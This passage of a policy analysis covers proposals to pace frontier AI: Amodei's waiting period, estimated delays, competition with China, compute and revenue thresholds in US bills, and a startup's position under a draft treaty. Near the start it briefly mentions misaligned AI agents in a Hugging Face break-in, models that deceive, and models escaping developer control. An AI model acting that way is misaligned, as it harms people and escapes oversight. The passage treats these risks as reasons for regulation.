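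He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more capable AI. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it for safety research.

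The Hugging Face break-in helped persuade him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His proposed legislation has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit is a waiting period, like SB 27's, during which a company couldn't use a new model to make future frontier models more capable. It would initially last "perhaps 60 to 90 days", and a qualified agency could extend it substantially (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

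Amodei wants to allow some uses of AI in AI research. For years, companies have used it for routine jobs such as speeding up calculations on their chips and writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human involved or able to follow the process. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow that, and he proposes the waiting period as a way to separate acceptable uses from dangerous ones.

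Amodei addresses these duties to "frontier AI companies", and the wait would apply to a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". So a large company could make a small improvement to a model and use it at once, whereas SB 27 would start the wait after any change to the weights. Amodei's version would burden routine work less, but somebody would have to decide how large an improvement must be to count as significant. A company could also make many small improvements and argue that none was significant.

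He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. Unlike the Great American AI Act, that would leave room for SB 27.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of the wait to itself. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that the company delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. Amodei said Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its alignment work, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

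In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful companies can make the risks very small. If the claim is wrong, a few extra months of careful work won't be enough.

### How much time the limits might buy

Several writers have used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long these measures would delay dangerous AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and an AI that could automate nearly all white-collar work. Larsen and Dean estimated the delay to the "intelligence explosion", the period of very fast progress that might follow once AI improves itself.

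| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
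| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

These estimates aren't independent, and Lifland's are medians from wide ranges. His figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous. The table is more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

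The six-week delay has so little effect in the model because Anthropic's other research continued during it. The delay could still have hurt Anthropic's business considerably, as Amodei suggests, while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

A waiting period similarly has a modest effect, because researchers can keep using the best model that has completed it, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. But the total delay can grow longer than the waiting period, because each generation of models helps build the next and the lost time accumulates.

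The rule would have more effect if progress sped up. If AI made research five times faster, the leading models would improve as much in 60 days as they used to in 300, so researchers using 60-day-old models would be much further behind. This also makes the rule more acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself. If they are right, an older model will be nearly as good as a new one, and the wait will do companies little harm.

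A cap has the advantage of slowing research immediately. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a cap as about equal to a deployment lag or slightly better, and favors combining the two if politically feasible. SB 27 combines them, although a few months earlier the AI Futures Project had advised choosing one or the other.

By these estimates, Amodei's 60 days would fall well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. But he proposes 60 to 90 days only as a starting point, and other parts of his legislation might slow development. A cap of about 15% comes closer to his goal, but he likes caps less.

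### Competition with China

A law that slows only American companies might help Chinese companies overtake them, though it would slow the Chinese companies too. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that the United States was four to eight months ahead. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods.

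The group gives other reasons to go ahead without China. China might choose to impose similar limits, since it also wants to avoid a disaster. If China didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. American companies are also poorly protected against theft by foreign governments, so if they race ahead, China might steal their best models. Time spent on security could leave the United States further ahead in the end.

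*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts more weight on chips. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments. Parrack considers several ways this could fail, such as China pooling its computing power when the United States couldn't, or getting around American export controls.

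SB 27's cap would remove much of this advantage while it was in force. If American companies used 15% of their computing for frontier research and Chinese companies used 64%, the United States would have 135 chips doing research for every 64 in China, a lead of about two to one instead of nine to one. With a cap of 7%, the two countries would be about level. This estimate ignores differences between the companies and assumes the cap would cover all American computing, but it suggests the United States could keep a strict cap for a while without falling behind if export controls held.

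Lifland accepts that one country can wait only so long. He believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

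Amodei also wants talks with China, along with strict export controls. He and Lifland disagree mainly about how much safer AI can be made in a year or two. If Amodei is right that careful companies could make the risks small in that time, the United States could do most of what is needed on its own. If the problem takes a decade to solve, a domestic slowdown is useful only as a way to reach a treaty.

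### Whether the limits would come too late

Lifland and colleagues want SB 27 to pass but fear it will do too little, too late. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives May 2027 as his median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, one month after the bill's limits would start. Lifland and colleagues expect it later in 2027.

If Kokotajlo is right, the cap would have almost no time to work before AI could do the research by itself. Passing the bill by April would also be very fast for a legislature. But a late start would weaken the wait less than the cap, because the wait matters most after AI has taken over the research. Lifland and colleagues think that, if things go quite well, the bill could gain about a year for the federal government to act and for more safety research.

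If the forecasts are too early, starting in April would reduce the United States' lead over China by slowing down models that weren't yet very dangerous. The AI Futures Project's staff disagreed in August about whether aggressive limits were worthwhile so early, but they all wanted to try moderate ones straight away so that auditors and officials would know how to run stricter ones when they needed them.

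## Which companies do the size tests cover, and which do they exempt?

SB 27 would cover a company only if it spends enough on research and has trained a large enough model. The spending requirement is a size test, which applies to the developer instead of the model. Most size tests come from AI safety laws, which make developers publish safety plans or report incidents but don't stop them from training. Drafters of pausing and pacing bills have borrowed thresholds from these laws. SB 27 uses the 10^25 FLOP threshold from the EU's AI Act, and the AI Kill Switch Act uses the $500 million revenue threshold from a 2025 California law. The safety laws are therefore a good guide to which companies a pause would cover.

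### From compute to revenue

The AI Act has no size test for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, so they can apply to a ten-person company as well as to Google. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk once its total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered a model if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At the middle price used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs $250 million, so the cost test would have made no difference at first. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the same run will cost $100 million after a little over two and a half years. From then on, the cost test would exempt larger and larger runs as computing got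 cheaper, whereas a fixed compute threshold alone covers more developers every year.

SB 1047 also dealt with developers who build on someone else's model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have counted as a new covered model, while a model fine-tuned with less would have counted as a derivative of the original. Fine-tuning at that scale costs about $75 million, so few startups would have reached the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

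A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only the large ones must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised its exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it thought less likely to develop powerful models.

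New York changed its size test before its law took effect. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. The final, amended version follows California and instead uses $500 million in revenue. A lab that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could have been a large developer under the first version but isn't one under the final version.

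Other legislators have copied the California model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds similar definitions in Illinois's SB 315 and in the Great American AI Act, the federal draft that would block many state laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that focus on published safety frameworks.

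### Rich labs with little revenue

Revenue is a poor guide to what a new AI lab can build. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars but earn far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that started selling in January 2027 and earned $3 billion by December would stay in the law's lower tier until 2028.

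Drafters also have to decide which revenue counts. SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, so a supermarket chain would become a large frontier developer if it trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. Counting only revenue from AI would avoid that, but a search company would then have to work out how much of its advertising income comes from AI.

The Great American AI Act makes the problem worse by applying a revenue test even to ordinary frontier developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that all frontier developers would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, and large ones would also have to pay a licensed outside organisation to audit them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could train frontier models without having to do any of this.

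Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went some way towards fixing this in a later bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, has three tiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes them as follows:

- A frontier developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish transparency reports and report incidents, whatever its revenue.
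- A large developer also has $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over the last 36 months. It must register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
- A very large developer has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It must also retain a licensed organisation for continuous assessment. About five companies are this big.

A lab without revenue would at least have to file the basic reports. But if the higher tiers require both revenue and spending, it would stay in the bottom tier even if it spent $10 billion.

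### The draft linked to Anthropic

Anthropic had proposed a different combination in its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Safety rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer with no customers could still be covered because of its spending. In *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, The Next Web expected the rules to cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

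In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The text doesn't name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, calls the draft a translation of the June proposal into legislative language, in a remark quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, explains that the draft divides developers into two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations is a frontier developer. Those that also meet a $500 million revenue test make up the tier of largest developers. The compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modification".

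The draft would also let a federal court in Washington suspend a model for an initial 45 days. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The order would block a model's release or use, so a company could presumably keep training other models during the suspension.

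Safety advocates thought this made a dangerous model too hard to stop. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm of an order to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz thinks the government should be able to stop the model first and argue about it afterwards.

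### Would it reach most of Silicon Valley?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft for covering too many companies. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued on 30 November that 10^25 FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, and that big labs could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

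Sacks is right that the threshold will reach smaller companies over time. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate assumed above, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run will fall from about $25 million today to $6 million in 2030 and $3 million in 2032, which a startup could afford with one good funding round. But most software startups use other companies' models and never train a model close to this size. To reach most of Silicon Valley, the draft would have to cover companies that only adapt existing models.

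It might do so, because it counts the compute used to train the original model as well as the compute used to fine-tune it. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spends $10,000 on fine-tuning. The total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the result is a frontier model. Whether the startup has "trained" it is open to interpretation. If a court decided that it had, Sacks's warning would come true quite soon. Congress could avoid this by counting only the compute that a developer uses itself.

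The revenue test would still exempt such a startup from the most expensive duties. Rijo says the biggest labs would have to publish safety plans and pay for outside evaluations every 180 days. A company with $10 million in revenue would be far below that tier, but it could still have to meet whatever requirements the draft sets for every frontier developer. In the Great American AI Act, the lower tier's duties are transparency and incident reports, which cost far less than the outside evaluations.

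The revenue test probably wouldn't limit the court's power to suspend a model. The draft tells the court to weigh the harm to "the frontier developer", and a company can be one without any revenue. A startup could therefore be exempt from the evaluations because of its size and still have its model suspended. That makes sense if the model is about to cause a disaster, since its danger doesn't depend on how much the company earns. Sacks's complaint about costs applies much less to a suspension order, which the government would have to justify for each model, than to a duty on every developer above 10^25 FLOP.

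### The case for counting revenue

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wants lawmakers to base size tests on revenue alone. It has a financial interest in the outcome because it invests in AI startups, including Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) make the firm's case that tests based on compute or training cost fail to separate startups from large companies, since both are trying to build good models, which are expensive.

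They also argue that nobody can say what a model cost when several companies helped develop it. For example, DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning a Meta model on about a million worked answers from one of its own models. The final fine-tuning probably cost less than $1,000. Producing the answers took research that very likely cost millions, and including related research at both companies might bring the total close to $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would cover the model only on the third figure.

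This is a serious problem for any rule based on the cost of a model, but a drafter could solve much of it by specifying which costs count. SB 1047, for example, counted the price of the computing used in a training run. Appenzeller and Perault object that this misses most of the real expense, as much as 90% of which comes before the final run. Their objection agrees with Denain and Wu's estimates and is a reason to count research spending as well, but it doesn't show that revenue is a better measure.

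Some critics object that compute thresholds go out of date. In 2023, PauseAI suggested requiring government approval for every model above a billion parameters. By 2025, that rule would have covered almost anyone with a competitive product, and some open models had 670 billion parameters. These critics doubt that regulators could raise the thresholds fast enough.

They see two advantages in using revenue. It shows that a company has succeeded in the market, and it pays for the lawyers and auditors that regulation requires. A low revenue threshold can still cover startups, and they criticise a Colorado proposal that would have exempted only companies with revenue of up to $5 million. They seem happier with a Texas proposal of $100 billion, and also mention a $550 billion cutoff from a federal bill about dominant online platforms. When they wrote, in May 2025, a safety law with a $100 billion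 revenue threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it most needed to cover.

The argument about lawyers and auditors is also much weaker when applied to a pause. Writing safety reports takes money, so it's reasonable to ask more of companies that have it, but a company doesn't need revenue to stop a training run. Stopping may hurt a startup badly for other reasons, but a regulator can't tell from the startup's income whether the run is dangerous.

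### Regulating the developer

In a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan also propose that rules for frontier AI should apply to organisations with certain characteristics, such as a given amount of annual spending on AI research or on compute. The rules would mostly concern the developer's procedures and activities, though some would still cover particular models and uses, with less emphasis.

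A test based on annual research spending avoids the difficulty with DeepSeek's model, because a company's accountants can add up that spending even if nobody can divide the cost of one model between two companies. It also covers the experiments and smaller runs that a compute threshold for single models misses, along with any dangerous work a lab does internally before releasing a product.

A rule that covers the whole company also covers its harmless projects. A drug company might spend $1 billion a year on AI models of proteins and have no interest in building a general-purpose system. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with frontier developers, so a law based on their idea would need some way to exempt the drug company. One option is a compute test for general-purpose models, which SB 27 uses. Spending tests also depend on honest accounts. A company just above the limit could reclassify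 some of its researchers as product engineers, much as companies reclassify engineers as researchers to claim research tax credits.

A spending test lets a company know well in advance whether a pause applies to it. A startup won't spend $1 billion by accident, but it could exceed a low compute threshold if a training run needed more compute than its engineers had planned.

### How many models will pass the thresholds?

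Sacks's warning about 10^25 FLOP is partly a forecast, and Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a more careful one in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They estimated that the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, which is an average of 3.4 and 6.3 with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They then assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

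This training compute was then divided among models of different sizes. In data from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest consistently received about 90% of the compute, and those in the next band down received about 9%. In 2023 the top band had 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for eleven models averaging 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The program filled each band with randomly sized models until it had used up the compute, and repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

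The table gives the median for each year and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results. The first three rows count all models released so far. The last row counts only that year's new models.

| Threshold | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
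| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

By April 2025, Epoch AI had counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. The forecast's median estimates for the end of 2025 were 45 and 7.

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would delay growth in the number of models covered by about two years. The number of models above the lower threshold is forecast to reach 77 at the end of 2026, and the number above the higher one is forecast to reach 81 at the end of 2028. If Congress raised the draft's threshold to match SB 53, it would face the same complaint again before long.

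A threshold tied to the largest training run would cover about 15 new models a year throughout the period, a steady number that a regulator could plan its staff around. The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP, by contrast, would rise to nearly 50 in 2028. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. But many training runs last longer than three months, so a developer could begin a run above the threshold and finish it below, or the reverse if the largest model turned out to be smaller than regulators had thought.

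The forecast depends heavily on how concentrated the industry is. If the year's largest run takes half of all training compute, at most two developers can do a run that size. If it takes 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning allowed for any share in between. They also tested their method on 2020–2023, and the true counts always fell within its 90% range. But they had used those years to help build the model, which makes the result less reassuring. The true count of models within a factor of ten of the largest was above their median in three of the four years, and in 2021 it was 19 against a median of 9. The forecast of a steady 15 a year could therefore be too low.

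These figures also count models, not companies. The 165 models above 10^25 FLOP could come from 15 developers or from 60, and a law with a size test might cover only a few of those developers. But the forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, and there could be far more of those companies than original developers.

### Four developers

The practical differences between the tests are easier to see with some invented developers:

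- **A large lab** has $20 billion in revenue, spends $15 billion a year on research and has trained a model with 10^27 FLOP.
- **A lab with no revenue** has raised $3 billion, spends $1.5 billion a year on research and gives away its only model, which took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost $500 million to train.
- **A startup** has $8 million in revenue. It downloaded a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP, which cost $250,000.
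- **A university** has $3 billion in revenue from fees, grants and hospitals. Its computer scientists have trained a small model with 10^22 FLOP, for $25,000.

| Rule | Large lab | Lab with no revenue | Startup | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Covered | Covered | Exempt, as its own training is too small | Exempt |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
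| RAISE Act, as first passed | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| SB 53 | All duties | Basic duties only | Exempt | Exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Bottom tier, if the others require revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Covered | Covered by its research spending | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anthropic-linked draft, on compute and revenue | Upper tier | Lower tier | Unclear | Exempt |
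| SB 27 | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |

The laws differ little in how they treat the large lab or the university. The university's revenue is six times SB 53's limit, but it is exempt because it uses too little compute. A law that used only revenue would cover the university and exempt the lab with no revenue, which has trained a model 20,000 times larger. The version of New York's law that legislators passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities engaged in academic research, however much compute they used.

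The startup is exempt from most of the rules, either because its base model is below 10^26 FLOP or because the rule also has a financial test. That could change simply because the next open model it downloads took more compute to train, say 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would then be unclear under the laws with a 10^26 threshold, as it is under the Anthropic-linked draft, whether fine-tuning makes the startup responsible for all the compute used to train the model.

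The choice of test matters most for the lab with no revenue. Rules based on compute or spending cover it in full, while rules based on revenue put it in a lower tier. If California turned SB 53's upper tier into a pause, the large lab would have to stop but this one could continue, even though its model took twice as much compute as the law's threshold. Investors and researchers would then have a reason to move to labs without revenue. Covering labs that meet either a revenue or a research spending threshold, as Anthropic did in June, would close most of that gap, though a lab that kept its research budget at $900 million would still avoid the pause.

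## What would happen to a startup with experiments under way?

The size tests in the American bills exempt most startups. The draft treaties have no size tests, so a small firm would have to check its chips, training runs and research ideas against the treaties' rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues is detailed enough to work out what that would involve.

Take a startup with 64 H100s, which would have cost about $2 million in 2025. If it trains at 40% of their peak speed, its cluster does:

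64 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP per second

The startup then reaches 10^22 FLOP in 4.6 days, 10^23 in 46 days and 10^24 in 457 days. It would have to train continuously for well over a year to break the ban on new models above 10^24 FLOP, but it would need approval for any run longer than about 4.6 days.

The table lists six things the startup might do. An optimiser is the rule a training program uses to adjust the parameters after each batch of errors.

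| Experiment | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 64 H100s | Treatment under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try a new optimiser on a 100-million-parameter model, 2 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^18 | 47 seconds | No approval needed, but possibly banned research |
| Fine-tune a downloaded 8-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10^19 | 32 minutes | Free to proceed |
| Train a new 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^22 | 4.7 days | Approval needed |
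| Train a new 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 | 38 days | Approval needed |
| Train a downloaded 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion more tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 | 58 days | Banned, as post-training above 10^23 |
| Train a new 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 | 463 days | Banned |

### What happens to the chips

The startup's cluster is four times the size the draft allows outside a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find such clusters, list them and gather them into declared facilities. The treaty would forbid splitting the chips among four offices to get under the limit. The startup's government would have to give 14 days' notice before the chips moved, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer.

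Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could do this through eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes, which would entitle the owner to compensation. A startup that rents chips in a large commercial data centre would probably not have to move anything, because the operator would declare the whole building.

Inspectors at a declared facility could still ask for a description of each job and rerun some jobs to check the descriptions. The technical body could also slow the connections between chips to restrict training, which needs much faster connections than inference does. A startup there could then serve its customers but might be unable to train, even though the draft lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. If the inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

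A team that only fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter model would avoid all this. It could finish in about four hours on eight H100s, half the permitted cluster size. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so a hobbyist might manage the same computation at home in one or two weeks.

That team could still need approval if it ran enough experiments. Developers often run a hyperparameter search, training many versions of a model with different settings and keeping the best. The draft counts a "large-scale" search as a training run. A search with 210 fine-tuning jobs of this size would pass 10^22 FLOP, though no single job would come close. The draft doesn't define "large-scale", so the team would have to ask whether its search counts.

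### Getting a run approved

To train the 7-billion-parameter model, the startup would apply through its own government and then wait for the American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom could demand changes.

The draft sets no deadline for their answer, although it gives a government accused of breaking the treaty five days to explain itself. At the middle rental price used earlier, 64 chips cost about $3,500 a day, even when idle.

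Engineers also change their plans during training, for example when a model stops improving or its errors suddenly jump. The technical body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the startup would have to report each one it used. For any other change, the startup would presumably have to stop the run until the body approved it. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training.

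Above 10^22 FLOP, the startup could use only methods on the approved list. The draft defines methods broadly to include a model's architecture, its optimiser, how engineers choose or generate data, and how they divide the work among chips. It doesn't provide a first version of the list. If the list covered everything in common use in 2025, it would barely affect a startup that follows published recipes, but a short list could make the startup rebuild its training code.

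A startup whose main product is a better training method would be in more trouble. It couldn't use the method in the larger runs that would show whether it works. Asking for approval could also be risky, because Scher and colleagues would have inspectors treat any new method found in a run as evidence of restricted research. The founders would do better to first ask the technical body's research division, which would answer researchers' questions about what is allowed and could change the categories at their request.

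### Research that needs hardly any computing

The approved list doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP, but the draft's restrictions on research have no lower limit. Testing the new optimiser takes the startup's cluster 47 seconds and uses less than an eight-thousandth of the compute at which approval is first required. The test could still be illegal, even though the startup might get permission for a 38-day run using familiar methods.

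The draft restricts research into training methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable, or "dramatically reduce" the computing needed to develop them. It also restricts work on better AI chip designs and on methods for training across scattered machines outside monitored facilities. A startup that wants to train models over the ordinary internet would therefore run into these restrictions however few chips it owned.

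Suppose the new optimiser cuts the compute needed for training by 20%. Few people would call that dramatic, so the wording of the article seems to allow it. In their notes, though, Scher and colleagues write that the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. They have good reason for this broader reading, because ten successive improvements of 20% would cut the compute needed by almost 90%. But the broader reading would make much everyday engineering illegal, and the startup couldn't tell from the draft which reading would apply.

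The technical body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and made it available for review. Banned research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it, or lend chips for it. These rules would apply in every member country involved, so the startup couldn't avoid them by hiring an engineer in one country to run chips in another.

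Governments could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some former AI research organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Interviewing most of those 5,000 is feasible, but the startup's engineers are probably in the larger group, so governments would have to rely mainly on penalties and on most people's wish to obey the law.

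A startup that applies AI to a particular problem would have much less to worry about. The draft permits and encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. A model that reads X-rays clearly qualifies. But if the startup found that the best way to read X-rays was to build a better general model and then show it X-rays, building that model could be restricted research.

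### Exemptions and existing models

The technical body could also make exceptions to the training limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director-general considered safe. An exception could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller run. The United States or China could veto any exception.

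Unless and until the technical body wrote an exception for medical models, a medical startup would face the same limits as any other developer. Even with an exception for its training runs, the startup would have to keep its 64 chips in the monitored facility.

For most startups, the rules on existing models would matter more. The startup could keep running any model it had already downloaded, and could train it further up to 10^23 FLOP, with approval needed above 10^22. The formula for training compute turns those limits into amounts of text:

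| Downloaded model | Tokens before approval is needed | Tokens before the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 70 billion parameters | 24 billion | 240 billion |

The fine-tuning team uses only 1 billion tokens, so it could also adapt the larger model without approval. A company that wanted to train an old model on a new language or a large body of new code might need approval.

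The draft doesn't specify whether the compute used in successive rounds of training on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a startup could repeatedly train an old model without approval, using just under 10^22 FLOP each time. If it is, anyone who downloaded a modified model would need to know how much training its previous owners had done, which those owners might not have recorded.

### A run in progress on the first day

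Scher and colleagues' treaty has no clause for training already under way when it takes effect. Developers must report a run before it starts, which a startup can't do for a run that has already begun. The nearest rule says that a government that finds a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and that only the technical body can let it resume. Most naturally read, this means the startup would have to stop and apply for approval. The provision for a 120-day grace period covers gathering up the chips and doesn't mention training.

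What happens to a startup in the middle of a run depends on whether computing done before the treaty counts toward the approval threshold. Suppose the startup is four days from the end of a 46-day run of 10^23 FLOP when the treaty takes effect. It has about 9 × 10^21 FLOP left, just below the threshold. If the earlier computing counts, the startup must stop with more than 90% of the work done. If it doesn't, the startup can finish without telling anyone.

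The other problem is whether a half-trained model counts as "an AI created before this Agreement", which would subject it to the lower limit for post-training. Suppose the startup is halfway through a nine-month run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model already counts as created, the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP is post-training and illegal. If it doesn't, the startup can apply to finish. Drafters should add a sentence to the treaty that settles both questions, since some developers will be in the middle of a run on whatever date the drafters choose.

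The other proposals would treat the startup differently:

- **Miotti's treaty** would require proof of safeguards above 10^21 FLOP, which the startup reaches in 11 hours. Above 10^24, there would be no point in finishing a run, because the treaty would also ban possessing and using the model.
- **PauseAI** wants an agency to approve new training runs for models above a certain size, such as a billion parameters. The word "new" suggests that a run already under way could finish, but the proposal doesn't spell this out.
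- ***A Narrow Path*** would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, which would take the startup more than 12 years. It would also require one for a cluster of about 100 H100s, so the startup would be exempt until it bought around 40 more chips.

Letting smaller runs continue, as OpenAI did during its pause in August 2026, may be more practical. OpenAI could clear its suspended research jobs one at a time because it already knew what each job was, but an international body would be learning about thousands of jobs for the first time.

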